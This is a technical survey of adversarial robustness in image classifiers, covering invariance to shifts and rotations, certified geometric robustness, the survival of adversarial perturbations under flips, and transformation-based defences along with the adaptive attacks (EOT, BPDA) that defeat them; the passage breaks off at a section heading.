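Shifts can fool vision transformers too. Michaeli and Soudry searched for the most harmful shifts of ImageNet photographs, moving either the crop window or the image by fractions of a pixel. Their alias-free transformer kept a higher worst-case accuracy than the four ordinary designs they tested, although its guarantee covers only circular shifts.

Robustness to shifts does not extend to rotations. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests DINOv2 by using its features to label the object at each pixel. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.76 for both ordinary and circularly shifted images, but fell to 0.46 after a quarter turn and 0.48 when the image was upside down. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) finds that averaging over positions makes convolutional networks more robust to shifts but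 not to rotations of up to 20 degrees.

In vision-language models, an image encoder turns a picture into features, which a language model uses to answer questions. The difficulty with rotation may lie in how the model uses these features. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier could identify the rotation angle of handwritten characters from the encoder features of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 83.3% accuracy, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The full model was only 50.7% accurate on a test with rotated characters.

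Another approach is to turn the image upright before classifying it. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) uses large pretrained models to choose the most natural-looking of eight orientations. In one comparison, accuracy on rotated images was 72.1% with this method, 72% with augmentation and 73.2% with both. These are averages over fixed rotations, so accuracy would be the same or lower if an attacker chose the worst rotation for each image.

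### Training on the worst transformation

Running a full grid search for every training image would multiply the training time by hundreds. Engstrom and colleagues instead tried ten random movements at each step and trained on the one with the highest loss, which made training about six times slower. They also tested having the network classify several randomly moved copies of an image and return the most common label. The copies were turned by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image size.

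| Method | CIFAR-10, grid search | ImageNet, grid search |
|---|---|---|
| standard training | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| random augmentation | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| worst-of-10 training | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| worst-of-10 training and voting | 77.3% | 56.5% |

Worst-of-10 training left accuracy on the original ImageNet photographs at 76.1%, avoiding the 10-point loss from random augmentation. Voting on its own was less dependable. It lowered the standard MNIST network's accuracy under the grid search from 26.0% to 18.8%.

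Yang and colleagues also penalised differences between the network's outputs for the original and moved images, as Bökman and Kahl later did for flips. The network then minimises

L(f(x'), y) + λ · D(f(x'), f(x)),

where x' is a moved copy of the image x, f gives the class scores, D measures how far the resulting class probabilities differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under the grid search from 71.2% to 77.5%. A variant that found x' with five gradient steps reached 78.9%, so gradients can be useful in training even though they make a poor attack. The penalty also helped when the network simply trained on one random movement per image. In that case, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 73.5%, slightly above worst-of-10 training without the penalty and at much lower cost. Yang and colleagues repeated some of the tests with a grid of 7,500 movements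 instead of 775, and accuracy fell only slightly.

They also prove that invariance need not reduce accuracy. Suppose the images divide into separate sets, each containing all the allowed versions of one image. If we take a network's scores for one version in a set and assign them to every other version, the worst-case loss cannot increase, because the worst case already covered those scores. So there is always an invariant network with the lowest possible worst-case loss. If all versions in a set also have the same correct label, the network with the lowest worst-case loss has the lowest ordinary loss too.

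The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any invariant function. It does not carry over to pixel perturbations, because the sets of permitted perturbations around different images can overlap. In practice, the effect on accuracy for the original images depended on the dataset. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, which naturally appear at various angles. On SVHN, worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised accuracy under the grid search from 18.9% to 92.7% and accuracy on the original images from 95.5% to 96.1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the original images fell from 92.1% to 90.4%.

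### Proving that no rotation works

A grid search can miss a harmful angle between two grid points. A certificate is a proof that no transformation in a given range changes the label. For shifts by whole pixels, a program can produce this proof by checking every case, since shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give only 49 images. Rotations of up to 10 degrees give infinitely many images, so a program can't check them one by one.

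Proofs for pixel perturbations cover only small changes in pixel values, and a rotation can make large ones, so the program has to work out which images the rotation can produce. Interpolation makes this difficult because it computes each new pixel value from four old ones. Their weights change with the angle, and a different set of four is used when the sampling point crosses into another grid cell.

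Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, present a system called DeepG that encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines. In their example, an MNIST digit turns by up to 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians. DeepG finds the lower line for one pixel in three steps:

1. It computes the pixel's value at a few random angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The line 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle, fits closely beneath them.
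2. It checks the angles in between. At 45 degrees the line gives 0.36, but the pixel's value is only about 0.30, so the line is too high there. DeepG calculates a limit on how fast the value can change with the angle, then divides the range into smaller and smaller intervals until it has a reliable bound on the largest such error.
3. It lowers the line by that bound, which gives 0.97 − 0.90φ.

The same procedure gives an upper line. A separate program then follows all the images between the lines through the network, layer by layer, and computes bounds on the class scores. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

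Earlier methods gave each pixel a fixed minimum and maximum. Those ranges include impossible images, in which one pixel has the value it would take if the image were rotated left and another the value it would take if the image were rotated right. DeepG's sloping bounds exclude many of these images because they make every pixel's range depend on the same angle. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images, compared with 28.4% for the earlier method. A random attack succeeded on another 10.8%, so fewer than 2% remained undecided.

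A network may be robust even when a verifier fails to prove it. Balunović and colleagues trained an MNIST network on random shifts and tested it on shifts of up to 2 pixels, including fractions of a pixel. A random attack succeeded on 4% of the images, but DeepG could certify only 46.5%. Adding adversarial training on pixel perturbations raised the certified share to 77.0%, probably because the unrealistic images within DeepG's linear bounds resemble small pixel perturbations.

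*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common label. For shifts with mirrored borders, the alteration is a random shift. Shifting by 2 pixels and then by 3 is the same as shifting by 5, so an attacker's shift only moves the range of random shifts, and its effect on the vote has a known limit. Rotations do not combine this way, because turning an image by 15 degrees twice interpolates it twice and gives a different result from a single turn of 30 degrees.

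For rotations, Li and colleagues therefore add random noise to the pixels instead and test the smoothed classifier at many closely spaced angles. At each angle, the label is certain to stay the same for any image within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are bounds on the vote shares of the top class and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 99% and 1%, R is about 1.16. If every angle in the range produces an image within R of one of the tested images, the proof covers the whole range. As in DeepG, a limit on how fast the image changes with the angle rules out surprises between the tested angles.

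For rotations of up to 30 degrees on CIFAR-10, this method certified 63.6% of all test images, and DeepG only 10.6%. Its certificates are weaker, however, because they allow a 0.1% chance of error and apply to the smoothed classifier, which may need thousands of noisy copies at each angle. The method also blackens everything outside a central circle so the corners cannot affect the result.

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified their smoothed classifier on 30.4% of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Under their strongest attacks, it was right 37.8% of the time, barely more than an ordinary network's 37.0%, so smoothing provided a guarantee but little extra robustness. On CIFAR-10 it provided both, with 69.4% accuracy under attack compared with 21.4% for an ordinary network.

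*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) speeds up DeepG's approach by replacing its step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, the new system certified 65% of CIFAR-10 images, as DeepG did, but took 7.6 seconds per image instead of 2,390. On MNIST with rotations of up to 30 degrees, it certified 86% of images when the range of angles was divided into 6-degree intervals and 98% with 1-degree intervals. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses the pixel values more tightly by using bent lines instead of straight ones. It certified 91% with 6-degree intervals but took about 25 times as long per image as the new system.

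Larger images are still difficult to certify. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified only 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

Robustness to changes in a camera's viewpoint is even harder to certify. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tests networks from a competition for verification software. When the camera rolled by up to 5 degrees, which only rotates the picture, the method certified 61% of MNIST images and 69% of CIFAR-10 images. When the camera tilted up or down by the same angle, which also distorts the perspective, the figures fell to 5% and 10%. For traffic-sign classifiers, the method certified no images under any camera movement. In many cases it ran out of time, but earlier tests had already found these classifiers vulnerable to simple pixel perturbations.

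## If an adversarial image is flipped, does it still fool the network?

Usually it doesn't, if the attacker aimed at one particular wrong label and did not plan for the flip. Attacks that settle for any wrong label survive more often. The answer also depends on what moves. With an image x, a perturbation δ and a transformation T, researchers run three different experiments:

- They transform the finished adversarial image and classify T(x + δ), so the image and the perturbation move together.
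- They move only the perturbation or only the image, and classify x + Tδ or Tx + δ. The perturbation then lies over a different part of the image.
- They transform the clean image and attack it afresh, which gives Tx + δ' with a new perturbation δ'.

### If the network is exactly invariant

Suppose f(Tz) = f(z) for every input z, and T only rearranges pixels, as flips, quarter turns and circular shifts do. Rearranging the sum of two images gives the sum of the rearranged images, so

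f(Tx + Tδ) = f(T(x + δ)) = f(x + δ).

If δ fools the network on x, then Tδ, which is the same size, fools it on Tx with the same wrong label. Because T has an inverse, the converse also holds, so the successful perturbations of the two images match one to one. An image and its flipped copy are therefore equally far from the decision boundary.

*You can't have it all* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2020) states the consequence for a whole dataset in terms of the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack. For an exactly invariant network, the highest possible fooling rate at a given perturbation size must be the same on the transformed images as on the originals. The gradients that attackers use are transformed along with the images, by the law in the first section, ∇f(Tx) = T∇f(x).

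Kamath and colleagues include rotations among the transformations that preserve a perturbation's size, but this is exact only for quarter turns. At other angles, interpolation can erase a perturbation. For example, one that alternates between +ε and −ε from one pixel to the next vanishes wherever a new pixel falls halfway between two old ones. Some perturbations of the rotated image also have no counterpart of the same size on the upright image, so the perturbations of the two images no longer match one to one.

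### A two-pixel example

A network with two inputs shows how the three experiments can give different results. It gives an image with pixel values a and b the score 3a − b − 1.5 and predicts "cat" if the score is positive. The image (1, 1) scores 0.5 and looks the same when flipped. An attacker lowers a by 0.2 and raises b by 0.2, as FGSM would. The result, (0.8, 1.2), scores −0.3, so the attack succeeds. Flipping it gives (1.2, 0.8), which scores 1.3, so the network predicts "cat" again, with a higher score than before the attack.

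The score ab − 1.5, by contrast, is exactly invariant to flips. On the image (2, 1), lowering b by 0.3 reduces the score from 0.5 to −0.1, and flipping the adversarial image leaves the score at −0.1. But if the attacker flips only the perturbation, lowering a by 0.3 instead of b, the score is 0.2 and the attack fails.

| | 3a − b − 1.5 on (1, 1) | ab − 1.5 on (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| original image | 0.5 | 0.5 |
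| adversarial image | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| adversarial image, flipped | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| original image with flipped perturbation | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| flipped image, attacked afresh | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Moving a perturbation while keeping the image fixed can therefore stop it from working, even if the network is perfectly invariant. A new attack succeeds in both columns, so the flipped image is no safer than the original.

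*An Efficient Pre-processing Method to Eliminate Adversarial Effects* (2019) uses a linear score to explain why flipping stops attacks. The perturbation changes the score by its product with the weights, and a flip can change that product. But a flip does not always undo the attack. For example, take a two-pixel image (1, 1) with the score 3a − b − 1.5. Lowering both pixels by 0.3 takes the score from 0.5 to −0.1, and it stays there after a flip because the two pixels are equal.

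Splitting the weights (3, −1) into a symmetric part (1, 1) and an antisymmetric part (2, −2) shows which attacks survive a flip. Flipping a perturbation preserves its effect through the symmetric part and reverses its effect through the antisymmetric part. The perturbation (−0.2, +0.2) doesn't change the symmetric part's contribution to the output, but it lowers the antisymmetric part's contribution by 0.8. After a flip, it raises that contribution by 0.8 instead. The antisymmetric part contributes zero on the clean image (1, 1), so a test on clean images alone would never reveal that part.

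### How much of the attack has to remain

If a network is only roughly invariant to a transformation, a transformed adversarial image still fools it when the attack's margin (the wrong label's lead in score) is larger than the amount by which the transformation reduces it. This reduction must be measured on the adversarial image, because the clean image's score can change by a different amount. In the two-pixel example, flipping the clean image leaves the score at 0.5, but flipping the adversarial image changes the score by 1.6, more than five times the attack's margin of 0.3.

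The same condition can be written in terms of the attack's strength. Suppose the correct label leads a certain wrong label by g on the clean image, whether flipped or not. The perturbation moves the scores by E in favour of the wrong label, which then wins by E − g. If a share r of this effect remains after the flip, the wrong label still beats the correct one when

rE > g.

In the two-pixel example, g is 0.5, E is 0.8 and r is −1. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary has an E barely larger than g, so it still fools the network after the flip only if almost all of its effect remains. An attack can lose more of its effect and still work if it goes far past the boundary, or if the wrong label already scored almost as high as the correct one on the clean image.

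Measurements on photographs show the same contrast between clean and adversarial images. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) shifted 1,000 clean images by up to 10 pixels in each direction and found that the average loss of four networks hardly changed. *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2020) shifted, scaled and rotated 1,000 adversarial images made for one of those networks, Inception-v3. Their average loss was highest with no transformation. Transforming the images made with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, reduced their loss sharply.

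Ordinary mistakes are also less stable than correct predictions, and *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) uses this instability to detect both ordinary and adversarial errors.

### Flipped ImageNet photographs

Lindqvist (2022), in *Symmetry Defense Against CNN Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, tested flips on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with random flips. The attacks perturbed the unflipped photographs, and the same network then classified the adversarial images with and without a flip. PGD took 100 steps towards a randomly chosen wrong label. Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches and needs no gradients, succeeded if the network gave any wrong label.

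| Attack | Limit | Accuracy, not flipped | Accuracy, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 77.26% | 77.15% |
| PGD, L2 | 0.5 | 34.27% | 76.13% |
| PGD, L2 | 3 | 0.03% | 73.74% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 4/255 | 0.00% | 74.27% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 16/255 | 0.00% | 70.13% |
| Square Attack, L2 | 5 | 40.0% | 71.9% |
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 0.05 | 4.9% | 47.5% |

At an L2 limit of 3, flipping the images restored about 95% of the accuracy lost to PGD. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 3 made PGD far more damaging on the unflipped images but lowered accuracy on the flipped ones by only 2.4 points, so for most photographs the flip must have removed nearly all of the attack's effect on the correct label.

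On clean photographs, accuracy differed by only 0.11 points between the two orientations. As with the two-pixel image, this near-symmetry did not predict how differently the network would respond to an adversarial image and its flip.

A poster by Lindqvist compares the flip with inversion, which replaces each pixel value p with 1 − p. The network had also trained on inverted images. PGD with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.00%. Flipping the adversarial images raised accuracy to 72.74%, inverting them to only 33.09%, and doing both to 72.40%. Inversion reverses the sign of the perturbation but leaves every part of it in place. The flip therefore seems to work mainly by moving the perturbation to positions where the network responds to it differently.

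The poster also reports that when PGD started from flipped photographs, accuracy again fell to 0.00%, and flipping the resulting images back raised it to 72.87%. The network was equally vulnerable in both orientations, but most perturbations worked only in the orientation they were made for.

### Does the target matter?

Testing the flip on attacks with random targets probably makes it look more effective than it would be against an attacker who accepts any error. In one of Lindqvist's examples, the attack makes the network label an Appenzeller, a breed of dog, as a snorkel, and flipping the image restores the correct label. Suppose the correct label leads "snorkel" by 10 on the clean photograph but leads a similar breed by only 2. The attack shifts the scores by 18 towards its target, and a sixth of that shift, 3, remains after the flip. This is less than 10, so the correct label beats "snorkel",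 but it is more than 2, so an attack aimed at the similar breed would still succeed. Untargeted attacks tend to end at such similar labels because they are the easiest to reach.

Square Attack was the only untargeted attack in Lindqvist's tests. At its L-infinity limit of 0.05, the flip restored only about three fifths of the lost accuracy, even though PGD's largest limit, 16/255, was slightly higher. At the L2 limit of 5, where Square Attack was weaker, the flip restored most of the lost accuracy. But Square Attack also uses a different method from PGD. Its patches are much coarser than PGD's patterns and may damage the image wherever they lie. Without an untargeted version of PGD, these tests can't separate the effect of having a target from the effect of the attack method.

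Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, tested Inception-v3 against two untargeted gradient attacks, FGSM and BIM, both with a limit of 0.1, and against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation that produces a chosen label. They compared the network's class probabilities before and after each transformation using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. For each transformation, they chose the cut-off that best separated clean from adversarial images. The table gives the share of images above the cut-off.

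| Transformation | Clean | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horizontal flip | 12% | 99% | 80% | 41% |
| shift by 1 pixel in each direction | 9% | 100% | 78% | 32% |
| rotation by 10° | 13% | 96% | 78% | 52% |
| rotation by 30° | 27% | 93% | 83% | 79% |

For 59% of the BIM images, the divergence after the flip was below the cut-off of 0.13. By Pinsker's inequality, no single probability for these images changed by more than 0.26. A wrong label with a probability above 0.76 before the flip therefore remained the top prediction. BIM tends to produce very confident errors, so most of these images probably still fooled the network.

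The Carlini-Wagner images could be fragile because of their specific target or their narrow margin. PGD does not minimize its perturbation, yet PGD images with random targets were also fragile in Lindqvist's tests. The target may therefore matter more than the margin, but the two studies used different networks and measures.

Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, trained one network on ordinary MNIST handwritten digits and another on flipped ones. They made untargeted adversarial images against the ordinary network, then flipped those images and tested them on the other. Because the two networks were trained separately, the test mostly measures how well attacks transfer between networks, rather than whether a flipped adversarial image still fools the network it was made for. PGD succeeded on 75.66% of the images, FGSM on 53.82%, the Carlini-Wagner attack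 on 9.03% and DeepFool on 2.31%.

If every filter in the second network were mirrored, it would classify upright digits, so the flip in the data and the flip in the network largely cancel out, leaving the difference between two separately trained networks. The results still illustrate the role of the margin, because PGD can push an image far past the decision boundary, while the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool keep it close to the boundary.

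### Different labels for different orientations

An attacker can also choose a separate wrong label for each orientation. Tan, Cai and Asif (2024), in *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, search for a single perturbation δ that minimises

Σᵢ L(f(Tᵢ(x + δ)), yᵢ),

where the transformations Tᵢ are no flip, a horizontal flip and a vertical flip, and the targets yᵢ are three different labels. An exactly invariant network would give all three versions the same label, so at most one of the three targets could succeed.

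The tests used 1,000 photographs and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They included ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-L-16 and Swin-T. Each of the first three columns gives the share of images that received the label chosen for that column's orientation.

| Network | Not flipped | Flipped horizontally | Flipped vertically | Clean accuracy, flipped horizontally |
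|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.2% |
| ViT-L-16 | 93.4% | 92.8% | 96.1% | 98.3% |
| Swin-T | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.1% |

All three networks classified horizontally flipped clean photographs accurately, but one perturbation could still make them give unrelated labels to an image and its flip. Transformers therefore have the same weakness as convolutional networks. With other transformations, such as scaling and compression, Tan and colleagues tried up to 25 targets in one perturbation, but the success rate fell as the number of targets grew.

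These attacks are designed to account for the flip, so they don't show how often an ordinary attack on a transformer would survive a flip. Lindqvist's main results come from a single ResNet-50, and the follow-up, *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2023), studies XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, rather than newer image networks.

### Crops, shifts and rotations

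*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the destruction rate, which is the share of successfully attacked images that the network classifies correctly again after a transformation. An image counts as successfully attacked if the network classified it correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterward.

In an early test on MNIST, small movements often undid the attack. In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) increased each FGSM perturbation only until the label changed. Shifting the digits one pixel to the right then restored the correct label for 65.29% of 10,000 adversarial images. Cropping the images from 28 to 27 pixels and enlarging them again restored it for 78.28%. Graese and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are not a security threat to systems that read text. Their perturbations stopped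 at the decision boundary, though, so losing even a little of the effect was enough to undo the attack.

Thang and Matsui (2019), in *Image Transformation can make Neural Networks more robust against Adversarial Examples*, also found that rotating adversarial MNIST digits restored correct recognition. Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, describe a photograph of a Labrador that ResNet-50 classified as a tennis ball with 75.65% confidence after an attack. Cropping one row of pixels reduced the confidence to 50.25%, and a rotation of one degree restored the label "Labrador retriever". Further cropping gave "golden retriever", which shows that a transformation can remove the attack's chosen label without restoring the correct one.

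Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, claims instead that rotating an image does not cancel adversarial perturbations. Kumar relies on work by Athalye and Sutskever, who designed their adversarial images to withstand such changes. Kumar argues that rotation preserves the image's singular values, which are numbers that describe the matrix of its pixel values. This is true of quarter turns but not of rotations by other angles. Even for quarter turns, it would explain why Kumar's detector, which uses singular values, still recognises a rotated adversarial image, but not why a classifier would still mislabel it.

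Some attacks withstand rotation better than others, even when they weren't designed to. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested attacks designed to withstand random noise. Images from these attacks also had lower destruction rates than images from standard attacks when rotated, blurred or compressed. The test used images made for one network and classified by another, so the results also depended on how well the attacks transferred.

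### Moving only the perturbation

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, used PGD to make perturbations aimed at the class "bird", then moved them across 256 fixed photographs with circular shifts. The network was a ResNet-18 that sorted ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. Perturbations shifted by more than eight pixels produced the target label only 10% of the time, no better than chance. Shifts without wrap-around gave similar results.

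This could happen even in an exactly invariant network, as the score ab − 1.5 shows. An ordinary perturbation is made for one image, and its effect can depend on which edges and textures each part of it covers.

Park and colleagues also tested universal perturbations, each of which has to work on a large share of all images. These kept part of their effect when shifted, because they can't depend as much on lining up with one picture. Magnifying them reveals recognisable pieces of the target class, such as birds or the heads of dogs and cats, and the patches that look most like the target fool the network most often.

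## Does transforming an image before classifying it defend against attacks?

Transforming the image defends well against attackers who don't know about the transformation, and much less well against those who do. A fixed flip gives no protection against an attacker who knows about it, because they can perturb the flipped image. Defenders have therefore tried choosing the transformation at random, combining the predictions for several transformed copies, and adjusting the image until its transformed copies give consistent results.

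### Random resizing, padding and cropping

Many perturbations lose their effect when the image moves, so a defender can move every image at random and hope that the attacker cannot prepare for it. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each 299-pixel photograph to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame and filled the rest with zeros. A 299-pixel image has 33 by 33 possible positions, and across all sizes there are 12,528 combinations of size and position. The method requires no retraining, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 2.7 percentage points.

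The table gives the accuracy of a defended Inception-v3 network on ImageNet photographs, depending on what the attacker planned for. FGSM can change each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attacker plans for | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| no transformation | 96.9% | 98.3% | 52.4% |
| one fixed pattern | 97.4% | 98.2% | 51.8% |
| 21 fixed patterns | 62.9% | 81.3% | 32.8% |

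Without the defence, accuracy was 0% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, and 33.0% under FGSM. The defence looks most effective against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. FGSM uses the full perturbation it is allowed, and against an attacker who planned for 21 patterns, the network did no better than it had without the defence.

Even a one-pixel shift made a difference. In one test, a 330-pixel image could be placed in a 331-pixel frame in only four ways. The attacker optimised the perturbation for three of them and the defender used the fourth. Inception-v3 still classified 70.2% of the Carlini-Wagner images correctly. Xie and colleagues also combined random resizing and padding with an adversarially trained network and came second among 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition, scoring 0.924, compared with 0.773 for adversarial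 training alone.

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues cut 30 random 90-pixel squares from each 224-pixel photograph, enlarged them to full size and averaged the network's predictions for them. A ResNet-50 then classified 40% to 60% of the attacked images correctly, compared with about 76% of clean images without the defence. The attacker in this test had the network's weights but did not know about the cropping.

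### Expectation over transformation

Accuracy under Xie and colleagues' defence fell when the attacker planned for more patterns. They thought that planning for all 12,528 was "computationally impossible", but an attacker doesn't need to try every pattern. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), which looks for the image x' that maximises

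E[log P(y' | t(x'))] − λ · E[d(t(x'), t(x))].

Here t is a random transformation, E is the average over all transformations, P is the probability the network gives to the attacker's chosen label y', and d measures the visible difference from the original image x. λ sets how much that difference counts.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker can draw a few random transformations, compute the gradient through each one and average the results. This estimate is noisy but correct on average.

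The two-pixel network from the previous section provides an example of such an attack. Its score, 3a − b − 1.5, is 0.5 for the image (1, 1). Without a defence, an attacker can make the score negative by lowering a and raising b by slightly more than 0.125 each. If the defender flips the image at random, the average score over the two orientations is a + b − 1.5. The attacker now has to lower both pixels, and a decrease of slightly more than 0.25 in each makes the score negative in both orientations. The random flip doubles the perturbation required but doesn't prevent the attack.

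Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues also found in practice that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation. They tested EOT on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. The transformations combined rotation, shifts, rescaling, changes in brightness and random noise. After a random transformation, the network gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time and the correct label 0.9%.

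They also applied EOT to the surface pattern of three-dimensional objects, using simulated views from different angles and distances. They then printed a turtle that the network was meant to classify as a rifle, and a baseball it was meant to classify as an espresso. In 100 photographs of each, the network labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times and the baseball an espresso 59 times. It recognised the turtle twice and the baseball ten times.

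Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used EOT against both defences. With a limit of about 8/255, they lowered accuracy under random resizing and padding from 32.8% to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten random trials. They concluded that the earlier attack had failed because it overfitted to its 21 patterns; EOT draws new patterns at every step.

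EOT alone also defeated random cropping. Guo and colleagues had proposed other defences, including compression and rebuilding the image from patches of clean photographs, and some of these have no usable gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack them. The attacker runs the full defence to get the prediction but computes the gradient as if the defence had left the image unchanged or changed it in some simpler way. The resulting gradient is inaccurate, but it is usually good enough over many steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest of these defences.

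They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to a standard attack. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

### A vote among four versions of the image

Lindqvist's single-flip defence assumes that the attacker does not know about it. For attackers who do, Lindqvist proposes using four versions of each image: the original, its horizontal flip, its inversion (a photographic negative), and the flipped inversion. One network, trained on ordinary and inverted photographs with random flips, classifies all four. The defence returns a label if the network assigns it to at least two versions.

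The four transformations form a group, so if an attacker flips or inverts an image before submitting it, the defence still produces the same four versions in a different order. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Attack | Limit | No defence | Vote among four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 77.26% | 78.30% |
| PGD, L2 | 3 | 0.03% | 69.75% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 4/255 | 0.00% | 70.68% |
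| PGD, L-infinity | 16/255 | 0.00% | 65.26% |
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 0.05 | 5.3% | 49.0% |

Lindqvist describes these as results against an attacker with perfect knowledge, but each attack perturbs only one version of the image and ignores the other three. Starting the attack from the flipped or inverted version made almost no difference. With PGD at 16/255, accuracy was between 65.16% and 65.32% for all four.

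Only one further test used all four versions. It was an adaptive PGD attack that maximised the sum of the losses on all four, again with a limit of 16/255. Accuracy was 75.55%, ten points higher than under the ordinary attack and less than three points below the accuracy on clean images.

This figure overstates the defence's accuracy against an informed attacker, who could ignore the defence and use the ordinary perturbations. Accuracy at this limit is therefore at most 65.16%. The Square Attack, with a smaller limit of 0.05, reduced accuracy to between 47.7% and 49.0% on a sample of 1,000 images, depending on the starting version. An attacker with the larger limit of 16/255 (about 0.063) could use the same perturbations, so the upper bound is lower still. The adaptive attack therefore missed successful perturbations for at least a quarter of the images.

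Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list this pattern among the signs of a failed evaluation. An attack with access to the gradient should do at least as well as one without it, and if it does worse, it is probably stuck. They also recommend running many attacks and keeping the most harmful result for each image.

Lindqvist instead takes the 75.55% as evidence that the defence works, arguing that the network responds inconsistently to the four versions, so their losses mislead the attack. But the defence uses the same inconsistent outputs, and the attacker needs to know what the network will predict for each version. The gradient of the summed loss is correct whether or not the four predictions agree. In the two-pixel example, the network responds very differently to an image and its flip, yet the averaged score still leads to a successful attack.

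Results on real photographs also make this explanation doubtful. Tan, Cai and Asif used half of Lindqvist's pixel limit and almost always found a single perturbation that made a ResNet-50 assign three different chosen labels to an image and its two flips. They did not test inversion, and their network had different weights, but asymmetry did not stop them from using gradients to find a perturbation that worked for several orientations at once.

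The choice of loss could be part of the problem. Suppose an attack leaves the correct label with a probability of 0.9 on three versions of the image and one in a million on the fourth. The summed loss is 14.1, but the correct label still wins the vote three to one, so the attack fails. If the correct label instead has a probability of 0.3 on all four versions and the same wrong label has 0.6, the attack succeeds, yet the summed loss is only 4.8. Maximising the summed loss can therefore lead to an image that fails over one that succeeds. Picking one wrong label and lowering its loss on all four versions would be more reliable, because the defence fails if all four receive that label.

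This flaw alone probably doesn't explain the result, since 16/255 is normally more than enough for PGD to change an ordinary network's prediction. The adaptive attack may also have treated a target label as the true one. Lindqvist's other PGD attacks aim at a random wrong label by lowering that label's loss. If the adaptive attack maximised the loss of such a label, it would push the image away from the wrong label and leave most predictions correct.

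Similar mistakes are common. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their designers. Many of those earlier attacks maximised a loss that did not measure success, so they would have failed even with a perfect search. The researchers found no single attack that worked on every defence. They recommend starting with a simple attack on the whole defence and adding complexity only if that fails.

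One of the thirteen defences resembles the detectors in the previous section that compare a network's outputs before and after a transformation. It adds random noise to an image and raises an alarm if the class scores change in an unusual way. The scores of standard adversarial images change either more than those of clean images or suspiciously little. Tramèr and colleagues therefore perturbed the attacked image until its scores matched those of a clean image from another class, and the result also reacted to noise much as a clean image would. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, this lowered accuracy to 17%, and averaging over the noise with EOT lowered it to 0%.

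### Averaging the scores

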